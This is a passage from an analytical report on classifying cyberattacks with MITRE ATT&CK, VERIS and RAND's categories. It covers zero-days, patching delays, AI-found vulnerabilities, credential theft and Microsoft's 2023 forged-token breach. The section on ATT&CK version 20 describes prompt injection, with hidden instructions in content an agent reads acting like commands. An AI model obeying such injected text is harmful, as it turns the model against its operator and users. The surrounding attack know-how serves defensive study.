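The last grade matters because people often take an entry in ATT&CK as proof that attackers have used the technique. SCYTHE, a company that sells simulated attacks, told its readers that attackers must already be using two techniques, Generate Content and Query Public AI Services, because version 19 lists them. That may well be true, but under the rules that Strom and colleagues describe, the entry alone does not show it, and a reader should check whether the entry cites any cases.

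MITRE applies a stricter standard to evidence about named groups of attackers. Every technique in a group's profile needs a public source that readers can check, and leaked or classified material is not accepted. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, so the profiles are incomplete. A group may also have a short profile only because it is good at avoiding detection.

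When MITRE learns of a new behaviour, it can add a technique, add a sub-technique or extend an existing entry. It decides based on the attacker's goal, how the attacker carries out the action, and whether defenders need new ways to detect or prevent it. Unlike SQL injection, process injection, in which an attacker hides code inside a program that is already running, qualified for its own entry because the core behaviour is distinctive and hard to block without also blocking legitimate software.

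This explains why ATT&CK is a poor inventory of software flaws. A single technique covers the MOVEit flaw and thousands of others, while ways of hiding on a machine have dozens of entries. Strom and colleagues state that ATT&CK does not list every attack vector against software.

#### What it is bad for

Many companies use ATT&CK as a scorecard, colouring in the techniques that their security products can detect, but Strom and colleagues discourage aiming for full coverage. Looking up a computer's network settings, for example, is a technique that attackers use to learn about a network, but support staff also do it routinely. An alert each time would overwhelm the analysts, so it may be enough to keep a record that they can consult later. A company can also mark a technique as covered when it detects only one of the ways to perform it.

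Nor is a list of techniques enough to identify an attacker, since many groups use the same ones.

ATT&CK is still widely used despite these warnings. MITRE (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organisations called it "critical" or "very important" to their security strategy. The figure comes from an announcement promoting ATT&CK, but changes to the catalogue affect many people. MITRE still decides on those changes itself. In February 2026 it set up a council with members from government, universities and companies such as Microsoft and Google, but the council can only advise on the content.

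### Versions 19 and 20

MITRE keeps separate collections for mobile phones and industrial control systems. The main one, for ordinary company networks and cloud services, has grown a good deal:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public release (May 2015) | 9 | 96 | None |
| Version 19 (April 2026) | 15 | 222 | 475 |
| Version 20 (October 2026) | 15 | 227 | 479 |

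Much of the growth came from covering more systems, and some came from splitting existing entries into narrower ones, so it does not measure how many new kinds of attack appeared.

#### Splitting Defense Evasion

Strom and colleagues expected tactics to stay fairly stable because attackers' goals rarely change. But MITRE had split data collection and data removal into separate tactics, because they happen at different times and defenders can catch them in different places. In 2019, it also added the Impact tactic for attacks that damage or disrupt.

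Version 19 made a larger change, replacing the tactic Defense Evasion with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April. Defense Evasion had become the largest column in the matrix, with 47 techniques in MITRE's earlier layout compared with 34 in the next largest. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* calls it the framework's "most bloated" tactic.

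MITRE separates Stealth from Defense Impairment by what the attacker intends. An attacker who gives a malicious program the name of a harmless one wants security tools to overlook it, which is Stealth. Switching the security tools off is Defense Impairment. The distinction is useful to defenders because the two call for different responses. When a program has been renamed, the company's tools still work but need to examine programs more closely. When the tools have been switched off, the company may notice only that they have stopped reporting.

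The change made work for anyone who had labelled their own records with the old tactic. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's security software, describes this work. Elastic updated the detection rules it supplies, but customers had to go through their own rules by hand and decide whether each one was about hiding or about disabling something. A few techniques had moved to other tactics altogether. Impair Defenses, a technique that many rules referred to, had been removed, and its parts had new numbers.

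The worst problem was that MITRE reused the identifier TA0005, which used to mean Defense Evasion and now means Stealth. Alerts in Elastic's software keep the label they had when they were created, so a search for TA0005 returns old alerts about all kinds of evasion mixed with new ones only about hiding.

Suppose a company had 100 alerts a month under the old tactic, 60 about hiding and 40 about disabled tools. After the change, its chart for TA0005 would drop to 60, and a manager could easily report a 40% fall in evasion even though the attacks had not changed. Elastic advises searching for both new tactics together to get a continuous series, which mostly works but misses the techniques that moved elsewhere.

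Users had some warning, because D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* had reported the plan after a conference presentation, when the second tactic was still going to be called Impair Defenses. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), a MITRE research centre that works with companies, also has a website that lists exactly what changed between any two versions of ATT&CK. Companies still had to work out what their own rules were meant to catch, which was the slow part.

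Published findings have the same problem, and nobody relabels them. Anthropic, an AI company, mapped the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious use and found that they had used AI for "all 14 tactics". There are now 15 tactics, so although the finding is still sound, a reader needs to know which version it refers to.

#### AI in version 20

MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October describe the biggest change in version 20 of ATT&CK as wider coverage of recent attacks, including an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. They also mention new techniques that target or use AI. Two of these involve prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an AI system instructions that its operator would not want it to follow. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's study guide to the new version, lists them as Direct Prompt Injection, where the attacker addresses the system, and Indirect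 Prompt Injection, where the instructions are hidden in something the system reads, such as a web page. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, adds the removal of data through AI agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf.

ATT&CK already mentioned prompt injection before giving it two techniques of its own. The mention was a remark in another entry that some attackers may use invisible characters to hide prompts in emails or documents, and it appears in a version 19 changelog from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. SQL injection is decades older but is still only a detail of a broader technique.

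Both techniques come under Execution, the tactic for getting a system to run an attacker's code. A sentence in plain English can belong there because, when an AI agent can use tools, the sentence can have the same effect as a command. MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, is much more detailed.

### VERIS and the help-desk incident

A VERIS record covers one incident under four headings. The actor is external, internal or a partner, such as a supplier. The asset is whatever the incident affected, which can be a server, a laptop, a document or a person. The attribute is the property that the asset lost: confidentiality, integrity (being correct and unaltered) or availability. Between them comes the action, which has seven types:

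| Action type | Example |
|---|---|
| Malware | A program that encrypts files for ransom |
| Hacking | Using a stolen password or an exploit |
| Social | Deceiving someone by telephone |
| Misuse | An employee looking up a neighbour's medical record |
| Physical | Stealing a laptop |
| Error | Emailing a file to the wrong person |
| Environmental | A flood in the server room |

Three of these can occur without an attacker in the usual sense. ATT&CK does not cover a flood or a misdirected email, because it describes only what adversaries do. A record can also include several actions, so the analyst does not have to choose a single label. "Unknown" is a valid answer in most fields.

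An analyst might code the invented help-desk incident like this:

| What happened | ATT&CK, version 20 | VERIS |
|---|---|---|
| The call | Stealth: Social Engineering (Impersonation) | Social: pretexting by phone; the asset is the help-desk employee |
| The login | Initial Access: Valid Accounts | Hacking: use of stolen credentials |
| Finding the server | Discovery: Network Service Discovery | Hacking: footprinting, if recorded at all |
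| The exploit | Privilege Escalation: Exploitation for Privilege Escalation | Hacking: exploiting a vulnerability, with room for its CVE number |
| The second copy in open storage | Nothing | Error, misuse or nothing |
| Copying the weights | Collection: Data from Network Shared Drive, or from Cloud Storage | Confidentiality: disclosure of company secrets |
| The attacker | Nothing, unless a known group | External; motive unknown |

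The call is hard to classify in ATT&CK. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes Social Engineering as covering manipulation through any channel, including help desks, so that technique fits the call well. But it is listed under the Stealth tactic, and this caller was trying to gain access rather than hide. Another analyst could choose the voice-call version of Phishing, which is listed under Initial Access. Strom and colleagues allow more than one technique for the same behaviour, so an analyst could legitimately record both, but a later count by tactic would then include the call twice.

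ATT&CK also has a tactic for taking data out of a network. It is left out here because the story does not include how the copy left the company, and Strom and colleagues tell analysts not to assume a technique unless it is stated in a report or is the only possible explanation.

The ATT&CK version records the attacker's actions and the purpose of each, which a defender needs to catch the next caller. It doesn't record how the company's files came to be exposed. Copying from a shared drive is the same technique whether the drive was open by mistake or the attacker had spent a month breaking into it. It also omits what the attacker took, so stealing a trivial file would be coded the same way as stealing the weights.

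VERIS records the loss and can also record the company's own mistakes, but classifying those mistakes takes some judgement. VERIS defines an error as something done incorrectly or inadvertently, and excludes deliberate choices that later turn out to be unwise. If the engineer thought the storage was private, the second copy was an error. If the engineer knew company policy forbade the copy and made it anyway to save time, it was misuse, even without bad intent. If there was no policy and the engineer saw no harm in the copy, neither category applies, and the record may omit the most important cause of the theft.

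The basic VERIS record also omits the order of events. It lists pretexting, stolen credentials and an exploit side by side, so someone reading only the codes could reasonably think the attacker broke in through the server and made the call afterwards. The ATT&CK tactics give some indication of the sequence, but they are not a timeline either, because real attackers go back and repeat steps.

Neither record shows whether the exploit was necessary, and Howard and Longstaff's chain had the same gap. The company's directors will probably want to know whether patching the server would have protected the weights, and the investigator will have to answer that in prose.

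## How do attackers use software flaws, and why separate unpatched flaws from zero-days?

In the invented help-desk incident, the caller became an administrator by exploiting a known flaw that the company had not patched. Exploiting a flaw that nobody else knew about would have given the caller the same rights, but the company would have had no patch to install. RAND therefore divides its vectors for running unauthorised code by who knows about the flaw and whether a patch exists, rather than by the mistake in the software.

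### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability starts when a programmer introduces a flaw while writing or changing code. Later, someone finds the flaw and reports it to the software's maker, the maker releases a patch, and each user either installs it or doesn't. An attacker who finds the flaw first won't report it.

Finding a flaw can take decades. Nearly every major video service relies on FFmpeg, a program library. In 2003, one of its programmers used a number to mean "empty" in a table, which did no harm at the time. A rewrite in 2010 turned the mistake into a vulnerability, because a specially built video could now make the program write outside the memory it was supposed to use. Testers fed FFmpeg millions of random files over the years and watched for crashes, but they missed the flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, found it in 2026 (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues,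 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*).

Depending on the flaw, an exploit may make the program crash, reveal data, skip a login check or carry out the attacker's instructions. Attackers often need more than one flaw. For example, many operating systems place their own code at random positions in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know where that code is and needs a second flaw that reveals the positions.

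RAND's classes correspond to periods in the flaw's life:

| Period | RAND's class | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker knows of the flaw, but the maker and the public do not | Individual zero-day, or zero-days at scale if the attacker has many | Limit what an attacker can reach through one broken program, and watch for unusual behaviour |
| The flaw is public, but there is no complete patch | Reported but not fully patched | Switch off the affected feature or block access to it |
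| A patch exists, but the target has not installed it | Patch exists | Install the patch |
| The target has installed the patch | None | Check whether anyone got in earlier |

A flaw that a researcher has reported privately falls between the first two rows. The maker knows about it, but users don't, so they can protect themselves no better than they could against a zero-day.

A flaw can go from being a zero-day to being an unpatched flaw while attackers are still using it. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. Attackers reportedly used it for months before it became public in 2014, and RAND notes that many systems were still vulnerable long after a patch was available. Whether Heartbleed counts as a zero-day or an unpatched flaw therefore depends on the date and the victim.

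### What each class implies about the attacker

Attackers need the least skill to exploit flaws that already have a patch, because other people have done the research. Ready-made toolkits let attackers with little expertise test a target for a wide range of known flaws. The criminals behind SamSam, a program that locked victims' files for ransom, attacked systems from 2015 to 2018 through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012. They had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018.

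When a flaw is public but not fully patched, attackers still don't have to discover it themselves, and even a company that installs every update promptly is exposed. For example, Microsoft took months to properly patch ProxyNotShell, a flaw in its mail server software, even though attackers were already using it widely. RAND connects the flaw with one of the largest hacks in British history. Sometimes the delay comes from the number of companies involved. PixieFail, a set of flaws in software that starts up computers, became public in January 2024 before every manufacturer using that software had released its own fix.

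Attackers have to find a zero-day themselves or buy one, at prices that RAND puts between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An earlier RAND study found that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider finding it. The spies behind Operation Triangulation used four zero-days against the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. An attacker can also be a private company, such as NSO Group, which developed an exploit that for years let its clients run spying software on any iPhone.

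The public evidence on zero-days at scale concerns access to them rather than attacks. RAND cites a Chinese law that requires people who find zero-days to tell the state before the maker, and reports that the state uses this information in attacks. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose zero-days or keep them for its own use. A 2017 leak indicated that the CIA had zero-days for phones, personal computers, routers and web browsers. RAND lists that leak under individual zero-days, although it seems to fit better under zero-days at scale. RAND gives no example of a single attack that used dozens of zero-days, and its experts disagreed widely about how feasible this vector was.

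Even so, the two classes are worth separating, because the number of zero-days an attacker has affects how far an attack can get. Suppose a company keeps its model weights behind three layers of protection, each running different software, and has a monitoring program that watches all three. An attacker with two zero-days can break two layers, or disable the monitoring and break one, but can't reach the weights either way. An attacker with 50 probably has one for every layer and for the monitoring too. The larger stock also makes the attacker less cautious, because each use of a zero-day risks exposing it, and that matters much more to someone who has only two.

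### Why known flaws stay open

Most companies still have plenty of work to do on the third row of the table, although the first attracts the most attention. Verizon took its figures on slow patching from scans of more than 13,000 organisations. It counted only flaws on the US government's KEV list, but included those of any age because attackers can suddenly return to old ones.

| Flaws on the KEV list | 2024 | 2025 |
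|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Not fixed at all | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of flaws to patch per organisation | 11 | 16 |

A flaw counts as fully fixed only when an organisation has patched every machine on which the scanner found it. An organisation that patched 999 laptops out of 1,000 would have only partly fixed the flaw. In 2025, 58% of the cases were partly fixed. The standard is demanding but reasonable, because an attacker may need only one unpatched laptop. The 43-day figure must understate how long full fixes take, since it can't include flaws that were never fully fixed.

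Verizon also used more than a billion separate records from one of its research partners. These track each flaw on each machine, so they show what share remains open each week. After 28 days, 35% were still open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. This is compatible with the much worse figure of 26%, because a flaw closed on most machines can still be open on others.

Verizon attributes this mainly to the volume of flaws growing faster than organisations' capacity to patch them. The partner's data contained 68.7 million instances of listed flaws in 2022, 295.8 million in 2024 and 527.3 million in 2025, while the number of organisations barely changed. The percentages imply that organisations closed about 216 million instances within 28 days in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025. They closed nearly 60% more instances but still fell behind, because the volume grew by 78%.

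One of Verizon's own findings suggests that limited capacity is not the only reason patching is slow. In every year of the study, between 60% and 70% of instances were still open after a week, even though the amount of work grew almost eightfold. If a staff shortage were the only problem, that share should have risen sharply. Fixed routines would explain the steady figure better. Many companies test a patch before installing it or wait for scheduled maintenance, and these delays don't depend much on how many patches are waiting. More staff would help with the backlog but might do little for the first week, when a new exploit is often most useful.

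The scanning data also end in 2025, before the large increase in discoveries by AI models.

### CVSS, EPSS and KEV

A company that cannot patch everything has to choose, and three public measures can help. They answer different questions.

CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attacker needs to log in first and how much damage a successful exploit could do. It does not measure how likely attackers are to use the flaw. People also disagree over individual scores, and too many flaws score near the top of the scale. According to RAND, almost 30,000 flaws in one decade scored at least 9, the threshold for "critical".

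The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its estimates change daily as new evidence comes in. KEV lists flaws that attackers have already exploited, and had 1,526 entries in February 2026.

The measures can easily disagree, as with these two invented flaws:

| Measure | Flaw in a file server | Flaw in a website plug-in |
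|---|---|---|
| CVSS (severity) | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| EPSS (chance of exploitation within 30 days) | 2% | 60% |
| KEV (known exploitation) | Listed since 2022 | Not listed |

CVSS and KEV rank the file server first, while EPSS ranks the plug-in first. EPSS is probably the better guide for this week, because a KEV entry has a date but does not show whether the attacks continued. Verizon and a research partner studied about 1,000 vulnerabilities over six years to see how often exploitation resumed after a pause. After a month without attacks, the probability that exploitation would resume within the next 30 days had fallen by about half. It had halved again after three months and once more after about nine. After roughly a year, past exploitation made almost no difference to that probability. Verizon concludes that a flaw with recent attacks may deserve priority over a listed one that has not been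 attacked recently.

Attackers still exploit old flaws. Nearly half of the listed flaws with detectable activity were under attack on 96% of days, on average. Four-fifths of these had been in the CVE register since before 2024.

KEV is also incomplete. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities whose exploitation first became known in the first half of 2026. His employer, the security company VulnCheck, saw attackers use 61 of them against real vulnerable machines that it runs as bait, and only 12 of those were in KEV. VulnCheck sells this kind of information, so it has an interest in the comparison, but a company that patched only KEV flaws would miss some that attackers were using.

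None of the three measures accounts for where a company runs the software. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 on a disconnected test machine can wait longer than one scored 6.5 on the public website. In June 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency that keeps the KEV list, told federal agencies to prioritize flaws by four factors: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control the exploit would give them.

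### What AI models have done with flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had not specifically trained to attack software. The model improved most over its predecessor at writing exploits. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts when tested on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181. These exploits worked against the engine on its own, which is easier to take over than a complete browser with all its defences.

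The Firefox flaws already had patches, as did those in a test on Linux. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025, and it chose 40 that looked exploitable. It wrote working exploits for more than half of them, each of which gave an ordinary user administrator privileges.

Mythos Preview also found and exploited zero-days. After several hours of scanning, and without human help beyond the initial request, it produced an exploit for a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The exploit let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain servers. The model also found remotely triggerable flaws in Linux, but Linux's other defences prevented it from producing a working remote exploit, even after several thousand scans.

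Anthropic first gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and these partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read) found flaws far faster than the projects patched them. By late May 2026, it had produced 23,019 findings, and the model rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious findings and confirmed that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects, and 75 had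 been patched. Many of the other reports were recent, and projects typically took two weeks to patch a flaw. Even so, some volunteers who maintain these projects asked Anthropic to slow down.

By about September, the backlog persisted, and Anthropic's public ledger listed only 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Garrity could not reconcile the two figures, but under either one, fewer than 2% of the findings had led to a fix. Where the ledger gave both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%, so the number of findings is a poor measure of danger.

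The security writer Bruce Schneier is more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complains that Anthropic has withheld the details. The complaint about secrecy is fair, although publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. His other objection doesn't apply to the Firefox result, because that test measured how well models exploit flaws that someone has already found.

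So far, attackers have used few of the flaws that AI is known to have found. Garrity traced 1,061 of these flaws and found confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that defenders' AI discoveries are not unusually dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about attackers' use of AI, because people who find flaws in order to exploit them do not disclose how they found them.

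In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who planned a mass attack using a zero-day in a popular administration tool. Based on the style of the code, Google had high confidence that they had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, the first such case it had identified. The exploit bypassed the second step of a two-step login, so the attackers still needed a valid password. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began. Google also observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending an AI model thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them.

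### Do zero-days at scale still point to a state?

Companies now have dozens of zero-days at once, though when RAND published its list in 2024, it was reasonable to assume that only a state could. Anthropic has thousands of undisclosed findings, and many of its partners each know of hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

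These organisations look for flaws to repair them, so the change matters mainly if attackers get the same access, which they could do by using a similar model or stealing the findings. RAND already counts secret access to other people's discoveries as part of this vector, and notes that Chinese groups have more than once obtained the US National Security Agency's exploits years before they became public. A large backlog of unreported flaws at an AI company would be an obvious target for the same kind of theft.

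The cost of searching for flaws has also fallen, though not as far as the market prices of zero-days may suggest. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 running Mythos Preview a thousand times on the OpenBSD operating system and found several dozen flaws. Many single zero-days sell for more than that, but the market price is for a working exploit, and the worst of the OpenBSD flaws could only crash a machine. An attacker also has to choose targets, avoid detection and get the stolen data out. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, found that most AI-enabled attacks in the first half of the year still used AI to add to existing methods rather than replace them.

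The known criminal case involved one zero-day, and no evidence so far shows a non-state attacker with dozens of working ones. For now, an attack that used many zero-days would point strongly to a state. That inference will weaken if criminals get models like Mythos Preview. In May 2026, Anthropic said it expected such models to become more widely available soon. Defenders will have the same models and may remove many of the flaws first, but only if they patch much faster than they do now.

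A company that protects valuable model weights should therefore plan for an attacker with many zero-days, even if governments are unlikely to be interested in it.

### When exploits follow patches within hours

A patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because an attacker can compare the software before and after the change to see roughly where the flaw was. The attacker must then write an exploit before the target installs the patch. Writing one used to take long enough to give defenders some time, but Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that experienced testers said would have taken them weeks.

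If this becomes normal, a flaw could be most dangerous on the day its patch appears, but it is not normal yet. Garrity found that in the first half of 2026 the median time between a vulnerability's publication in the CVE register and its first known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 200 vulnerabilities were known to have been exploited within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in earlier years, although far more vulnerabilities were being published. The true intervals may be shorter, because attackers can use a flaw for some time before anyone notices.

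The median also doesn't show how often defenders had no time at all. In the same period, 23.4% of newly exploited vulnerabilities were attacked on or before the day they were published. In 2025 the share was about 29%, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). Not all of these were zero-days, since a maker may release a patch before the CVE entry appears.

The boundary between an unpatched vulnerability and a zero-day was already unclear in practice. RAND lists flaws in Fortinet's remote-access products under "reported but not fully patched", although attackers exploited them in the days after a patch came out. Read literally, RAND's categories would place them with the flaws for which a patch exists. RAND's choice makes sense if "a patch exists" means that a careful company would have had time to install it, but RAND does not say how long that is.

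Three hours after a patch appears, a company that has not installed it is almost as exposed as it would be to a zero-day. It needs the same kinds of protection, such as strict default settings, a second login step and good logs. Anthropic recommends these because they do not depend on any single patch arriving in time. Unlike the victim of a zero-day, the company knows which program is at risk, so it can temporarily disconnect that program or search its logs for signs of an attack.

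The distinction is therefore still worth keeping, but an incident record should include the dates of the patch and the attack as well as the class. Otherwise, "unpatched vulnerability" could describe both a company that ignored an update for two years and one that was attacked within hours of the patch's release.

CISA's new rules account for this shorter interval. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, federal agencies have three days to patch the most dangerous flaws and must also look for signs of intrusion. Patching alone is not enough because it closes the flaw but does not remove an attacker who has already got in.

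## How does using a stolen credential differ from defeating the login check?

An attacker who has an employee's email password doesn't need a software flaw to get in. The attacker enters the password and the mail server opens the mailbox. The login check has worked, but it has admitted the wrong person. The check fails if a flaw in the server makes it open mailboxes without a password or accept a false proof of identity.

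A stolen credential and a defeated login check need different repairs. The company can cancel a stolen password. If an attacker has defeated the check, new passwords won't help, because the attacker wasn't using the old ones. Every account behind that check may also be open.

RAND puts these attacks in separate categories. "Compromising existing credentials" covers the abuse of credentials that a system properly assigned to a user, including passwords, cookies and encryption keys. "Undermining the access control system itself" covers attacks on the mechanisms that control access, such as login checks, encryption and permissions. One test is whether the system would have been right to accept the same item from its owner. A stolen password meets this test, but a forged token does not because it never had a rightful owner.

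### How attackers get credentials

In phishing, the attacker sends a message that leads the victim to an imitation of a familiar login page, which records whatever the victim types. Phishing is cheap; RAND cites a service that rents for $400 a month, gets past some multi-factor logins and supports tens of thousands of phishing emails a month. Attackers can also tailor the message to one person or organisation. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, used tailored phishing and similar tricks to reach sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung.

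In pretexting, the attacker often tells the false story to someone other than the account's owner. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) records that the criminal group Scattered Spider persuaded help desks to reset passwords and the second step of the login. Okta's *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* describes callers who posed as employees to get password resets, so they could change the bank details in payroll systems. In SIM swapping, the attacker gets a phone company to move a victim's number to another phone, which then receives the victim's login codes. One criminal ring stole $400 million in cryptocurrency from 50 Americans this way.

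Guessing a password means trying likely ones at the login page, which may block the account after a few attempts. A well-built system stores only a hash of each password, the result of a calculation that is hard to reverse. An attacker who steals the hashes can avoid the login page's limit by cracking them, which means running millions of guesses through the same calculation on another computer and looking for matches. Adding a different random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing stops the attacker from using tables of hashes computed in advance.

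RAND cites a finding that 6% of passwords are among the 1,000 most common. If 50 employees chose passwords the way everyone else does, the chance that at least one chose one of those 1,000 would be 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. An attacker who needs only one account can therefore expect to find one with a common password, even if nearly all the staff choose well.

Programs need credentials too, and programmers sometimes write them straight into the code, where anyone who can read the code can copy them. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, 5.5 of every 1,000 saved changes contained an unprotected secret. Toyota and Microsoft suffered breaches after exposing credentials there. Deleting a credential from the latest version of the code still leaves it in the earlier versions that GitHub keeps.

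Some malicious programs copy the logins that a browser has saved, and a long password doesn't protect against this. MITRE's *Steal Web Session Cookie* (2019) lists more than a dozen programs that take cookies from a browser's files or memory, including Raccoon Stealer and Lumma Stealer.

The first credential often gives access to very little, so attackers use it to find others. In the Sands Hotel attack, the intruders broke into a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior engineer's credentials from it and used them to compromise the rest of the network. RAND also puts reused passwords in this category. In 2012, hackers got into Dropbox with an employee's password that had leaked from LinkedIn, where the employee had also used it.

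RAND worries most about "break glass" access, which lets a few people reach highly sensitive material in an emergency or for legal reasons. It bypasses many of the usual defences, and some of the people who hold it are not technical. At an AI company, even an ordinary employee's login could help an attacker. If it let the attacker reset a customer's query limit on a model, they could collect enough answers to train an imitation.

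### What multi-factor login stops

Multi-factor login requires at least two different kinds of evidence, usually a password and something the user has, such as a phone or a hardware security key. An attacker who has only the password, whether guessed, cracked or bought, can't get in.

How well a two-step login protects against phishing depends on the second step. SIM swapping defeats codes sent by text message. The attacker who breached Uber in 2022 got past an authentication app by deceiving its user. A more general method puts a relay between the victim and the real website. The victim types a password and a code into the attacker's site, which passes both on within seconds. The real site accepts them and sends its reply back through the attacker's site.

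Security keys that follow the FIDO standard defeat the relay because the website's address is part of the exchange. A response the key gives to the imitation site won't work on the real one, even if the victim notices nothing wrong.

The relay is designed to capture the session token as well as the password. After a successful login, a website gives the browser this token, usually stored in a cookie, and the browser sends it with each later request so that the user doesn't have to enter the password at every click. An attacker who copies the token into another browser gets the user's access until the token expires or the site cancels it. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020) explains that this bypasses some multi-factor logins because the user has already passed the check for that session.

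A security key therefore protects the login but not necessarily the session that follows. If malicious software on the user's laptop copies the session cookie after the login, the attacker gets in even though the login check worked correctly.

MITRE recommends accepting logins only from registered devices and making cookies expire sooner. Earlier expiry forces attackers to steal cookies more often, which gives defenders more chances to catch them. But it also makes users log in more often, and people who see login pages all day may look less carefully at a fake one.

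### How the check itself can fail

Sometimes an identity check fails because its design is flawed. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and a trusted authority vouches for each certificate by signing a hash of it. In 2008, researchers exploited a weakness in a hash method called MD5 to make two certificates with the same hash. The authority's signature on the harmless certificate was also valid on the other, which let whoever held that second certificate act as a certificate authority. The researchers hadn't stolen a secret, and the authority's software had worked as designed.

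In other cases the design is sound but the program that carries it out has a mistake, as in the payroll program described earlier. A single attack can combine such a flaw with a stolen credential, like the one criminals planned and Google uncovered in 2026.

The check can also fail because someone has stolen a secret it depends on. In 2011, intruders breached DigiNotar, a certificate authority, and produced false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. The users hadn't given away their passwords beforehand, and the intruders hadn't stolen their access from Google. RAND places this kind of theft between its two categories, which seems right because the secret is an existing credential, but the thief can use it to undermine the checks that protect everyone who relies on it.

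Even RAND has difficulty drawing these boundaries. It lists what appears to be the same 2012 forgery of a Microsoft certificate under both broken encryption and stolen secrets, although the forgers exploited a weakness in the MD5 hash function.

RAND expects only a few states to be able to break the foundations of encryption. Once they have a method, each further use costs little, and they could easily use it 10,000 times a year. The category also includes backdoors planted in security products, which belong with the supplier attacks in the next section.

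### The forged Microsoft tokens of 2023

In May and June 2023, a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry members that examined major incidents, reconstructs the attack in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

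Access to a mailbox normally works like this:

1. The user logs in to Microsoft's identity system.
2. The identity system issues a token for that user and signs it with a secret key.
3. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox.

The mail service relies on the token's signature and doesn't require the password again, so anyone with the signing key can skip the login and write a token for any user. Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

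The key should have stopped working by then. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed. The company replaced its consumer keys by hand, stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage, and had no alarm to warn staff that a key was old.

A consumer key should not have opened government mail. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company began publishing information about its consumer and business keys in one place in 2018. Its code library checked whether a signature was genuine, but not whether the key was the right kind for the account. The mail system's developers switched to the shared source in 2022 and assumed the library checked both.

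With only the stolen key, Storm-0558 could have read consumer mail. The coding mistake would probably have done little harm by itself, since a genuine consumer token identifies only its own user. Together, the key and the mistake gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. In RAND's terms, the attack combined access to secret material with a code vulnerability in the access control system.

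#### Ten days on the wrong category

Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen credentials or compromised devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed its early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices, particularly iPhones and iPads, to look for stolen tokens, but the devices were not involved in the attack. Microsoft also sent Congressman Don Bacon an email prompting him to change his password, which couldn't keep the group out because it had never used his password.

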